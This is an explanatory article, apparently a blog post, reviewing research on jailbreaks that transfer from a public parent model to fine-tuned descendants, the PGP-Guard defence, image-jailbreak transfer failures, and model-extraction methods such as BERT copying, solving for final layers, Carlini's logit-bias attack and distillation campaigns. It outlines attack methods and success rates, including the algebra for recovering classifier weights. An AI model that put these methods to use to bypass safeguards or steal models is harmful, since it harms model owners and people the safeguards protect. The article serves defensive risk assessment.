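For each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker used the parent model to prepare a prompt. Tan and colleagues counted a success only if the prompt worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned target. Without an attack, both parents and targets refused nearly all the requests, so fine-tuning alone hadn't made the targets answer them.

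The table groups the methods by what the attacker knows. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to a request. AutoDAN repeatedly edits a readable prompt, and SCAV uses the model's internal activity. PGP is Tan and colleagues' own method. The last column shows the average of their figures for the eight parents.

| What the attacker has | Method | Range across parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
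| The target's own parameters | GCG | 29.6–70.2% | 49.8% |
| The target's own parameters | AutoDAN | 7.0–100% | 60.3% |
| The parent's parameters | GCG | 9.4–39.6% | 21.9% |
| The parent's parameters | AutoDAN | 2.8–78.6% | 37.3% |
| The parent's parameters | SCAV | 26.2–76.4% | 50.0% |
| The parent's parameters | PGP | 62.6–89.0% | 75.9% |
| Neither | Role-play prompts | 0–9.0% | 5.7% |
| Neither | Prompts in other languages | 11.0–25.4% | 17.1% |
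| "Neither", according to Tan and colleagues | GCG-Ensemble | 0.6–40.2% | 13.1% |

PGP's scores are high for an attack prepared without access to the target. On two other collections of harmful requests, they ranged from 54.4% to 93.4%. An automatic judge classified answers as harmful or not, so Tan and colleagues had two people read 50 answers counted as successes from one fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They rated 37 as specific enough to be useful and the other 13 as vague or incomplete. PGP's score on that model was 69%, which would fall to about 51% if only the useful answers counted.

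PGP also beat GCG and AutoDAN on average when those methods had the target's own parameters. GCG and AutoDAN were weaker methods, and an attacker with the target's parameters could use something better, so this result doesn't show that knowing the parent is better than having the target. When Tan and colleagues ran PGP directly against the eight parents, it succeeded 94.5% of the time on average. The drop from 94.5% to 75.9% is a rough measure of how much fine-tuning reduced the attack's success. GCG's success rate fell from 48% to 21.9%, so fine-tuning protected the targets much better against GCG than against PGP.

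Knowing the parent also does not help every method. Three parent-based methods that Tan and colleagues tested, not included in the table, averaged under 13%. Translating prompts into other languages, which requires no knowledge of the parent, averaged 17.1%.

### The exception, and the wrong parent

Tan and colleagues list GCG-Ensemble among the methods that ignore the parent, but according to their appendix, they prepared its prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and on Vicuna, which also descends from Llama 2. For the five targets fine-tuned from that chat model, the attacker therefore had the right parent and a close relative. This explains why GCG-Ensemble scored 40.2% on those targets, ahead of every parent-based method except PGP.

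On descendants of the other seven parents, where neither of GCG-Ensemble's two models was the right parent, it averaged a 9.2% success rate, compared with 21.5% for GCG using the right parent. The comparison isn't perfect, because GCG used only one model, but it suggests that knowing the parent roughly doubled the success rate of an ordinary attack. The gain varied, and for DeepSeek's descendants the wrong models did slightly better than the right one, at 19.0% against 17.2%.

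Surprisingly, GCG-Ensemble scored only 0.6% on descendants of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, even though that model belongs to the same family as the one on which Tan and colleagues prepared the prompts and differs mainly in size. An insurer that names only the family may therefore help attackers less than one that names the exact model, at least if they use this method, although an attacker could download every size and try them all.

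With PGP, using the right parent model mattered less. Tan and colleagues prepared prompts on each of the eight parents and tried them on models fine-tuned from the other seven. For many of these mismatched pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with 62% to 83% for the matched pairs in the same test. One mismatched pair had a higher success rate than its matched counterpart. But prompts prepared on the larger Llama 2 succeeded only about 37% of the time on average against models fine-tuned from other parents.

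This weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't remove it. An attacker with a good method who guesses wrong among the popular open models may still have most of the success that a correct guess would bring. Hiding the model's name could halve the success rate of a less skilled attacker.

Two well-known methods that learn only by querying the target scored between 0% and 5% on the five models fine-tuned from the smaller Llama 2. PGP scored 66% to 78% on them without any queries, and 75% to 85% when it could also send queries. For these targets, knowing the parent model helped an attacker far more than querying the target with either of those two methods.

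### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Tan and colleagues also investigated why some prompts still work after fine-tuning and others don't. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. If the parent model's hidden states differ between prompts that will transfer and prompts that won't, the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

They checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate two groups of points with a flat boundary. They prepared jailbreaks on the parent, tested them on several fine-tuned versions, and labelled each prompt by whether it still worked. They then trained a probe at each layer to predict the label from the parent's hidden state alone, and tested it on a fine-tuned version they had left out of the training.

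For the smaller Llama 2, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even when the left-out version was the only one for mathematics. Other parent models showed the same pattern. PGP builds on this by favouring prompts whose hidden states lie on the side of the probe's boundary associated with transfer.

However, an accurate probe isn't always useful for building attacks. When Tan and colleagues replaced the linear probe with two nonlinear ones, accuracy at the last layer rose from 77.4% to 80.5% and 82.7%, but attacks built on the nonlinear probes succeeded only 2% or 3% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear probe. The probes' accuracy shows that the parent's hidden states contain information about transfer. The success of the linear probe's attacks is better evidence that the linear direction is related to what causes transfer.

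Results stayed roughly stable when Tan and colleagues changed the learning rate for fine-tuning, trained for longer or used a different prompt format. Compressing the model to save memory also did little to help the defender. An extra round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences shape the model's answers, lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Prompts prepared on one fine-tuned version also worked moderately well on others made from the same parent, so an attacker who couldn't get the parent could use another firm's published version.

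The tests were limited to parent models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small by today's standards. Tan and colleagues did include two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, on which PGP scored 52% to 64%. But they fine-tuned these with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, so Δ was probably small. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give different results. They didn't attack any commercial product, where separate filters may check the prompts and answers.

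PGP also required other fine-tuned versions of the parent to train its probes, and in the main tests these included models tuned on tasks like the target's. That seemed to favour the attacker, but it may not have affected the results much. In a check on one coding model, PGP scored 76% when none of the other versions had learned coding and 72% when one had. On another target, it scored 59% with one extra version and 67% with three. All the fine-tuning data was public and fairly ordinary, however, and training on six years of closed insurance claims might move a model further from its parent than any of these datasets did.

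### Images that fail to transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), however, reports that jailbreak images prepared on one vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, generally did not work on another. The researchers had expected them to work because earlier researchers had fooled one image classifier with pictures prepared on another, and GCG prompts prepared on open models had reportedly jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They cite later work that casts some doubt on the GCG result.

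In one study, researchers attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Each attack was a picture, adjusted until the model would answer a wide range of harmful requests when given the picture alongside them. This always worked on the model used to prepare the picture but almost never on any other, even when the two models shared the part that processes images or the part that produces language. A picture prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

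Schaeffer and colleagues then tried an easier task, using models that started from identical parameters and differed in one detail of their training. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. When the models differed only in some extra training data, an image prepared on one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was prepared on. When one model had gone through an additional training stage, no attack transferred.

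They also followed a single model as its training continued. A picture prepared on that model after one pass through the data became less effective with each further stretch of training. By the end of the third pass, the score had fallen from about 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the 30% that the model reached without an attack.

The attack worked well when the researchers prepared it on eight models almost identical to the target, though not against the model with the additional training stage. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial system. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they tried hard to make image attacks transfer and mostly failed, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible.

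The two sets of results can be reconciled. An attacker can adjust a picture in very fine steps, and so can fit it to peculiarities of one model that no other model shares. Text allows only coarser changes, and PGP selects the ones likely to survive fine-tuning. This matches Demontis and colleagues' finding that irregular surrogates produce attacks that don't transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate, and reports much better transfer from an attack designed to avoid it. The 2024 failures may therefore be due more to the methods of the time than to any lasting strength of these models.

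The amount of training also differed. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models lightly, usually with one pass through a modest dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were still learning to connect pictures with words, so further training could change them greatly. A shared origin seems to matter less as more training separates the models.

### Rearranging the parent before fine-tuning

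Tan and colleagues propose PGP-Guard, a defence designed for cases where the attacker knows the parent model's name. Before fine-tuning, the defender secretly rearranges the parent's parameters in a way that leaves all its answers unchanged.

Some layers of a language model multiply the input by a table W₁, apply a simple function to each result, and multiply by a second table W₂. The defender shuffles the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way, so the output doesn't change. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, the defender multiplies some parameters by random factors and divides the parameters paired with them by the same factors. The shuffles and factors together form a secret key.

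PGP's average success rate fell from 62.6–89.0% to 16.4–33.8%. The best existing defence in the comparison reduced it only to 48.0–66.8%. A filter that rejects unnatural text had no effect, because PGP's prompts read naturally enough to pass. The fine-tuned models remained almost as useful. One model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, and the share of its Python code with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0%.

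An attacker could guess a key, apply it to the public parent and prepare attacks on the resulting model. Tan and colleagues tried this ten times on each of three parents. Even the best of the ten guesses succeeded only 29.9% of the time on average, and each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor.

It isn't entirely clear why the defence works. The rearranged parent gives the same answers as the public one, including to jailbreaks, so any protection must arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling alone shouldn't achieve much, because ordinary training methods treat all the units in a layer alike and would produce a shuffled version of the same fine-tuned model. The random factors change how far different parameters move during training, and probably account for most of the protection. Testing the two steps separately would show how much each contributes.

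PGP-Guard also depends on keeping the protected model's parameters secret. Tan and colleagues accept that someone who had them could work out something close to the key. The defence therefore suits a model that stays on the insurer's servers, and wouldn't have helped Cylance, which shipped its model to every customer.

### Attacking a model that sorts claims

A jailbreak defeats the parent model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the fine-tuned model inherits. The insurer's fraudster instead wants the model to put his claim in the "pay at once" category. The insurer's model learned its three claim categories during fine-tuning, so the downloaded parent lacks them, and he has to build a surrogate that has them.

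The fraudster could fine-tune the parent model on the public collection of accident claims. Demontis and colleagues' experiments suggest that a modest amount of similar data might be enough. But their surrogate models learned from correctly labelled examples, and the public collection probably doesn't record which claims this insurer would have paid without question. The fraudster would have to guess the labels or submit a claim to the insurer for each label he wanted to learn.

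He also needs the insurer's model to make a particular mistake, which is to put a false claim in the pay-at-once pile. The attack in *Headless Horseman* lowered a classifier's accuracy without controlling which wrong answers it gave. A similar attack might move the claim from the fraud team's pile to a claims handler's, where a person would read it. Getting it into the pay-at-once pile is harder, and depends on where the model sets the boundaries between piles. Those boundaries depend partly on the closed claim files, and he can't learn what is in them from the parent's name.

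The insurer can measure the risk better than the fraudster because it has the deployed model. Its engineers could build one surrogate from the real parent and another from a different popular model, training both on the public claims. They could then use each surrogate to prepare the same number of false claims and count how many the deployed model would approve. The difference would show how much naming the parent helps a fraudster.

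## Copying a model whose parent or design is known

A fraudster preparing a false claim needs a surrogate that shares a few of the mistakes of the insurer's model, while a competitor that wants to sell the same automatic claims service needs a copy that can do the whole job. Building either one is model extraction, and so is trying to recover the model's parameters.

### Three things a copy can match

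*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. A copy matches the original's accuracy if it is right about as often on some kind of input. It has high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original on every valid input, including the wrong answers. Suppose the insurer's model sorts 90 of 100 claims correctly. A copy could also sort 90 correctly but get a different ten wrong, so the two would agree on only 80. That copy would satisfy the competitor but not the fraudster, who is looking for claims that the insurer's own model pays by mistake.

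Some attackers want the model's parameters. A copy with all of them would have perfect fidelity, but a copy with different parameters can too, because many sets of parameters produce the same answers.

In most extraction attacks, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the deployed model as queries and records the answers. He then trains his own model on the pairs, treating the answers as correct. If the copy disagrees too often with the original on inputs he held back from training, he repeats the process with more inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls queries the most direct channel, and lists side channels and gradients among the alternatives for an attacker who can't send enough queries.

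In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers used this loop on an email filter made by Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide, so anyone with access to a filtered message could read its scores. Pearce and Landers collected messages with their scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to learn which words raised or lowered the score. An attacker could then word a malicious email so that the real filter would rate it well. The exposed scores were enough to train the copy without a description of the filter's design.

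### Copying BERT with nonsense

BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018. It turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. For several years, developers built text classifiers by adding a small final layer to BERT and fine-tuning the result. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues tested how easily such a classifier could be copied by an attacker who also started from BERT but had none of the classifier's training data.

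The researchers compared queries made of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary with queries made of real Wikipedia text. For tasks that need an input in two parts, they added simple rules. If the task was to compare two sentences, they made the second by replacing three words of the first. For question answering, they took random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark at the end, so even the questions about real Wikipedia passages were nonsense.

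The table shows how well the original and the copies did on real test inputs. The score for finding an answer in a passage is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The costs are estimates based on the prices of Google's commercial services at the time.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
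| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

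The cheap copy of the yes-or-no model is worse than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The other copies are good, considering that the attacker never saw a real example of the task. On SST2, a copy made with a tenth of the queries scored 89.6%. Hiding the model's probabilities didn't help the defender much. When the attacker received only the winning label, the Wikipedia copies of the three classifiers scored less than one percentage point lower.

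Agreement with the original was usually only a little higher than the copies' accuracy. The Wikipedia copy of the MNLI model, for example, gave the same answer as the original on 82.2% of real inputs. Agreement was much lower on nonsense inputs like those used for training, where the two SQuAD copies matched the original's answers with F1 scores of only 59.2 and 50.5. The copies could replace the original for ordinary customers but didn't reproduce its behaviour on all inputs.

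Surprisingly, an attacker can copy a question-answering model by using its answers to nonsense questions. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the model that differed only in their random starting point, and compared their answers. The five agreed closely on real test questions, with an average F1 of 90.4, but much less on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages (53.0) and on random words (41.2). Queries on which the five agreed made better training data for a copy. On nonsense questions where the models' answer was unanimous, human readers chose the same answer less than a quarter of the time.

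### When the attacker starts from the wrong model

BERT comes in two sizes, base and large. Krishna and colleagues tried every combination of sizes for the original and the copy, using Wikipedia queries.

| Original built from | Copy built from | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| Base | Large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| Base | Base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| Large | Base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

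When the original model was built from BERT-base, an attacker who knew this and also started from BERT-base did slightly worse than one who started from the larger BERT-large. When the original was a question-answering model built from BERT-large, an attacker who started from XLNet, a stronger language model from outside the BERT family, made a better copy (89.2) than one who started from BERT-large (86.1).

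Starting from some pretrained model did matter. When the copy was a small network without pretraining, it scored only 58.9. The same network scored 79.5 when it learned from the real questions and the original model's answers to them, so it wasn't too small for the task.

These results suggest that publishing the parent's name does little to help an attacker match a model's accuracy. The attacker is better off downloading the best model they can afford to train. Krishna and colleagues call matching architectures "a secondary concern". However, BERT and XLNet are fairly similar, and knowing the parent's name would presumably help more if the attacker's only available starting point were much weaker than the real parent.

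Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, based on tests with commercial products. They copied two embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, which customers could use only by sending text and paying for the result. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts.

Tamber and colleagues suspected that Cohere's model was built from BERT. Cohere had published the model's tokenizer, and the tokenizer file named a BERT tokenizer class. The model also accepted at most 512 tokens, like BERT, and returned lists of 1,024 numbers, like BERT-large. OpenAI's model accepted 8,192 tokens and returned 3,072 numbers, so it probably had another parent.

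Tamber and colleagues took about 8.7 million passages and search queries from a public collection, bought embeddings for them from Cohere and OpenAI, and trained BERT models to produce the same embeddings. The embeddings cost about $68 from Cohere or $88 from OpenAI, and renting a graphics processor added at most $198. On test searches from the same collection, scored out of 100 for how well the models ranked the results, a copy of Cohere's model trained on 100,000 examples reached 67.5. A copy of OpenAI's model reached only 64.9 with 400,000 examples, although the two originals scored about the same. The researchers think Cohere's model was easier to copy because it and its copy were both built from BERT. They advise companies to choose a parent that outsiders can't guess and not to reveal details unnecessarily.

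Their evidence for this is weak. The two products differ in more than their parents, and Tamber and colleagues tried copying Cohere's model only from BERT. The advantage also nearly disappeared on other kinds of search. There, the best copy of Cohere's model, made from BERT-large, scored 47.1 against the original's 52.8, and the equivalent copy of OpenAI's model scored 46.7 against 52.5. Cohere had also published its model's embeddings for the collection that Tamber and colleagues used. An attacker could therefore have got the training material for free, which seems more useful than knowing the name of a tokenizer.

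The original's training data can help more. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues copied four BERT classifiers by sending each one either the texts it was trained on, without their labels, or texts from other collections. One classifier sorted blog posts by topic with 97.1% accuracy. A copy made with its training texts reached 96.8%, compared with 88.2% for a copy made with the same number of product reviews and 83.1% for one made with news articles. Sending five times as many reviews raised the copy's accuracy to 92.8%. On the other three tasks, copies made with the training texts were between one and four percentage points more accurate than those made with the better substitute.

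The most useful part of the blog post for a competitor of the insurer may therefore be the name of the public collection of accident claims, which supplies thousands of realistic inputs. But the competitor, like the fraudster, would have to file a claim for every query, and filing even the 6,700 or so that were enough for SST2 would attract attention.

### Two defences and their weaknesses

Krishna and colleagues also tested ways to stop or detect the copying of their BERT models. In one, they trained a classifier to tell real inputs from the attacker's nonsensical Wikipedia queries, so that the service could return a random answer to anything suspicious. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, and did as well on queries made of random words, which it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy was lower, at 87.4%, on real MNLI inputs with the words shuffled.

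Krishna and colleagues see three weaknesses in this defence. Honest customers also send unusual inputs, and the service would give them random answers. An attacker who can collect real text for the task doesn't need nonsense inputs. An attacker who knows about the classifier could look for nonsense that gets past it, though the researchers inferred this from earlier work and didn't test it.

A variant of the defence trains the original model to reply that a nonsense question has no answer. Krishna and colleagues tried copying a question-answering model that could give this reply. It gave "no answer" to 97.2% of the random-word queries, and the copy scored 48.8 against the original's 80.4. But the attacker can see which queries got that reply and throw most of them away before training the copy.

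The other defence was watermarking, in which the service deliberately gives wrong answers to a few queries and keeps a list of them. If a suspiciously similar product later appears, the owner can send it the same queries and check whether it repeats the errors. Krishna and colleagues changed the answers to 0.1% of queries. A copy of the MNLI model repeated 52.8% of the planted errors after three passes through its training data and 87.2% after ten, while a copy made without watermarking gave the same wrong answers 2.8% of the time. The planted errors hardly affected the copy's accuracy.

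Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and it can't detect a copy that the attacker keeps private. An attacker who expects a watermark can also remove or hide the evidence. He could train in a way that limits how much the copy retains from any single example, retrain the copy on new queries, or make his product give a random answer whenever an input exactly matches one he sent to the original model.

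### Solving for the final layer

The attacks described so far train a copy, which may not end up close to the original. An attacker who knows exactly what most of the model contains can sometimes calculate the rest. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied classifiers made of a public encoder, such as BERT, and a private final layer.

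Take a classifier with three classes, such as the insurer's three piles. For each text, BERT-base produces a list y of 768 numbers. Suppose the developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the final layer. That layer multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. It does this separately for each class, so the raw score of class i is

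zᵢ = aᵢ,₁y₁ + aᵢ,₂y₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₆₈y₇₆₈ + bᵢ.

Each class has 768 weights and one bias, which makes 769 unknown numbers. The three classes together have 3 × 769 = 2,307.

The attacker can run the same text through his downloaded encoder, so he knows y. If the service returns the raw scores, he also knows z₁, z₂ and z₃. Each query then gives him three linear equations, one per class, so 769 queries give him 2,307 equations for the 2,307 unknowns.

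The calculation is the one that schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations. With an encoder that produced only two numbers, three queries would be enough for each class. If y = (1, 0) gives a score of 5, y = (0, 1) gives 4, and y = (1, 1) gives 7, then

a₁ + b = 5, a₂ + b = 4, a₁ + a₂ + b = 7.

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives a₂ = 2, so b = 2 and a₁ = 3.

For the full-sized problem, the attacker puts a 1 in front of each list y, to account for the bias, and writes the 769 lists side by side as the columns of a square table Y. He puts the corresponding scores in a table Z with three rows. If (b, A) is the table of unknown biases and weights, then (b, A)Y = Z, so (b, A) = ZY⁻¹.

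The inverse Y⁻¹ exists only if the queries are independent, meaning that no column of Y is a combination of the others. Sending the same text twice, for example, would waste a query. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that random lists of numbers are independent with probability 1, so the attacker can use almost any varied set of texts and doesn't have to design them. But computers round numbers, and with exactly 769 queries the rounding errors can grow, so in practice it is safer to send more queries and find the parameters that best fit all the equations.

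### When the service returns probabilities

Most services don't return raw scores. They convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Converting a model's raw scores into probabilities loses information. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, so no number of queries that return only probabilities can reveal the scores themselves.

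The attacker can still recover the differences between them. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the quantity below the line is the same for every class, so it cancels:

log p₂ − log p₁ = z₂ − z₁.

The right-hand side is again a linear function of y, with weights a₂ − a₁ and bias b₂ − b₁. The same is true of class 3. The attacker sets all the parameters of class 1 to zero and solves for the other two classes, which have 2 × 769 = 1,538 unknowns. He still needs 769 queries, because each one now gives two equations instead of three. His copy's parameters differ from the original's, but it returns the same probabilities for every text.

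If a service returned only the winning class, as the insurer's does in effect, the attacker would learn from each answer that one score was higher than the other two, but not by how much. He would have inequalities instead of equations, so this method wouldn't give him an exact solution, though he could still train a copy from the labels.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the calculation on BERT classifiers for SST2 and MNLI with unchanged encoders. Their copies gave the same answer as the original on every test input. Copying the SST2 classifier took 769 queries, and copying the MNLI classifier took about twice as many queries as the encoder has outputs. The queries could be ordinary sentences for the task, so a defence that looks for nonsense inputs would not detect them.

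### How fine-tuning breaks the solution

Developers often fine-tune the encoder together with the final layer. The deployed encoder then turns a text into a slightly different list, y′, which the attacker can't see. The scores he receives come from y′, but his equations use the public encoder's y. The difference between y and y′ varies from text to text, so no single correction to the weights and biases can remove it. Sending more queries improves the average fit, but he still can't recover the true weights and biases because his inputs are wrong.

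With the encoder fully fine-tuned, the SST2 copy agreed with the original on 83% of inputs after 1,821 queries. The MNLI copy agreed on only 44% after 3,456 queries, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Agreement fell steadily as the developers used larger training steps for the encoder, as one would expect if the size of Δ, the change made by fine-tuning, determines how useful the parent is.

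Leaving the encoder unchanged also makes the classifier less accurate. The SST2 classifier that the attacker could copy perfectly was right 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned one. For MNLI, the figures were 43% and 83%. A developer who fine-tunes for accuracy therefore also gets some protection from exact copying, and an attacker is unlikely to want a perfect copy of a classifier as inaccurate as the MNLI one with the unchanged encoder.

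Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They first trained a copy in the usual way, starting from the public encoder, to get closer to the fine-tuned one. They then replaced the copy's final layer with one calculated from the same recorded answers. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the original's training set, this improved accuracy in nearly all their tests, but by no more than about three percentage points. With only 1,000 to 1,500 queries, the combined method usually did worse than ordinary training.

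An attacker who knows part of a model exactly can still make a worse copy by using that knowledge badly. *Gecko* (2026) describes a way to run image models privately in which most of the model is public and only a one-layer head is secret. To test whether the public part helped in copying the model, the researchers sent it 6,400 unrelated pictures and trained three copies on the answers. The copy whose parameters were all free to change scored 85.71%. The copy that kept the known backbone (the main part of the encoder) fixed scored 83.38%, and the one that kept the whole known encoder fixed scored only 55.81%. The low score may be a result of the method, which trained the secret layer on unrelated pictures. If that layer is linear, an attacker who solved for it might do much better.

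### The last layer of a commercial model

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues applied similar algebra to commercial language models without knowing anything about the models' parents or parameters. Newer models have since replaced these, and the companies have changed their services, so the attack is now mainly of historical interest.

A language model's last step is to multiply a hidden state of h numbers by a large table, W, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much bigger than h. One of Meta's early Llama models, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so every list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists, each new one is a combination of those he already has. He can therefore learn h by counting the independent lists, and h is a good clue to the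 size of the whole model.

An attacker can also recover W itself from the same lists, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h table. The attacker can't work out this table because scrambling W and scrambling the hidden states in the opposite way would leave the model's scores unchanged.

No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. Carlini and colleagues boosted four tokens at a time until they joined the most likely token in the top five. They then read off the five log-probabilities and subtracted the known boost to get the differences between the scores. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary to get a complete list.

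Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For a small model called ada, they found a hidden size of 1,024 for about $1 and recovered the last layer for $4. For babbage, they found a hidden size of 2,048 and recovered the last layer for $12. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these two sizes but asked the researchers not to publish them. They estimated that extracting the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

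OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that the attack cost ten times as much if customers couldn't both use the bias and see log-probabilities in one request. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

OpenAI chose to leave details like the hidden size out of its technical report on GPT-4. Attackers can therefore use extraction to obtain part of a system's specification, and knowing the specification can also help them extract a model. Cryptographers have recovered all the parameters of much smaller networks, though they usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker doesn't know the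 architecture.

### Using the copy to attack the original

An attacker can also use a copy as a surrogate to develop inputs that fool the original. After copying their four classifiers, He and colleagues used each copy's gradients to find the words that most affected its answer. They put typing errors into those words until the copy got the answer wrong, then sent the altered texts to the original. The original misclassified between 35.5% and 64.9% of them, depending on the task. At Google's prices, the queries for the cheapest copy would have cost $7.10.

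Three methods that don't use gradients were less successful. On one set of customer reviews, the best of them fooled the original 27.5% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the gradient method. Their success also varied with the number of queries used to make the copy, so He and colleagues seem to have prepared these attacks on the copies too. The comparison is therefore better evidence that gradients help than that having a copy helps.

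The results for mismatched parents are more useful for deciding what to publish. They come from a classifier of news articles.

| Original built from | Copy built from | Copy's accuracy | Attacks that fooled the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

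Starting from the wrong parent reduced the copy's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but it reduced the success rate of attacks on the original by between 10 and 17 points. A competitor who wants a working product can therefore ignore the parent's name, but a fraudster who plans to use the copy to attack the original has a reason to look for it, because two equally accurate models can be wrong about different inputs. The figures come from one task and two sizes of the same model, so they are only a rough guide.

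He and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the probabilities that the original returned. Enough noise to make a difference cut the original's accuracy on the customer reviews from 85.5% to 63.2%. The copy trained on those noisy answers was right 82.7% of the time, so the company would have been selling a less accurate model than the thief's copy. The noise did make the attacks less effective, and they fooled the original 28.3% of the time.

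### Rebuilding GPT-2 from its description

An attacker with a good enough description of a model may not need to query it to copy it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released a small version but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. However, it published a paper describing the architecture and how it had collected the training data, from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for.

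In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, released a model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2. They had built their own dataset by following OpenAI's method, adapted public code for a similar model, and trained their model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on several standard tests. OpenAI released the original in November.

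Gokaslan and Cohen depended on the published description, because OpenAI had shared the largest model only with selected research partners and the public couldn't send it queries. The most valuable part of the description was probably its explanation of how the training data was put together, since the architecture was a modest change from an earlier public model and the code for the smaller version was already available. Gokaslan and Cohen's model matched the original's accuracy but had different parameters, and nothing in their method would have made the two models give the same answers.

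A description also helps someone copy a model only if they can afford to follow it. Training the largest models now costs far more than $50,000, so even a complete description would be of little use to someone without the necessary computers.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest reported copying operations relied on access to the model, and the published accounts of them don't mention any knowledge of its design. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4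 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.5, the parent of Cursor's Composer 2.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with ordinary customers' requests.

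A later report from Anthropic named seven companies and gave much larger figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, through over 3,500 accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and Alibaba then used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models. The report also accused Moonshot of secretly passing some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's replies, which would have given Moonshot free realistic queries.

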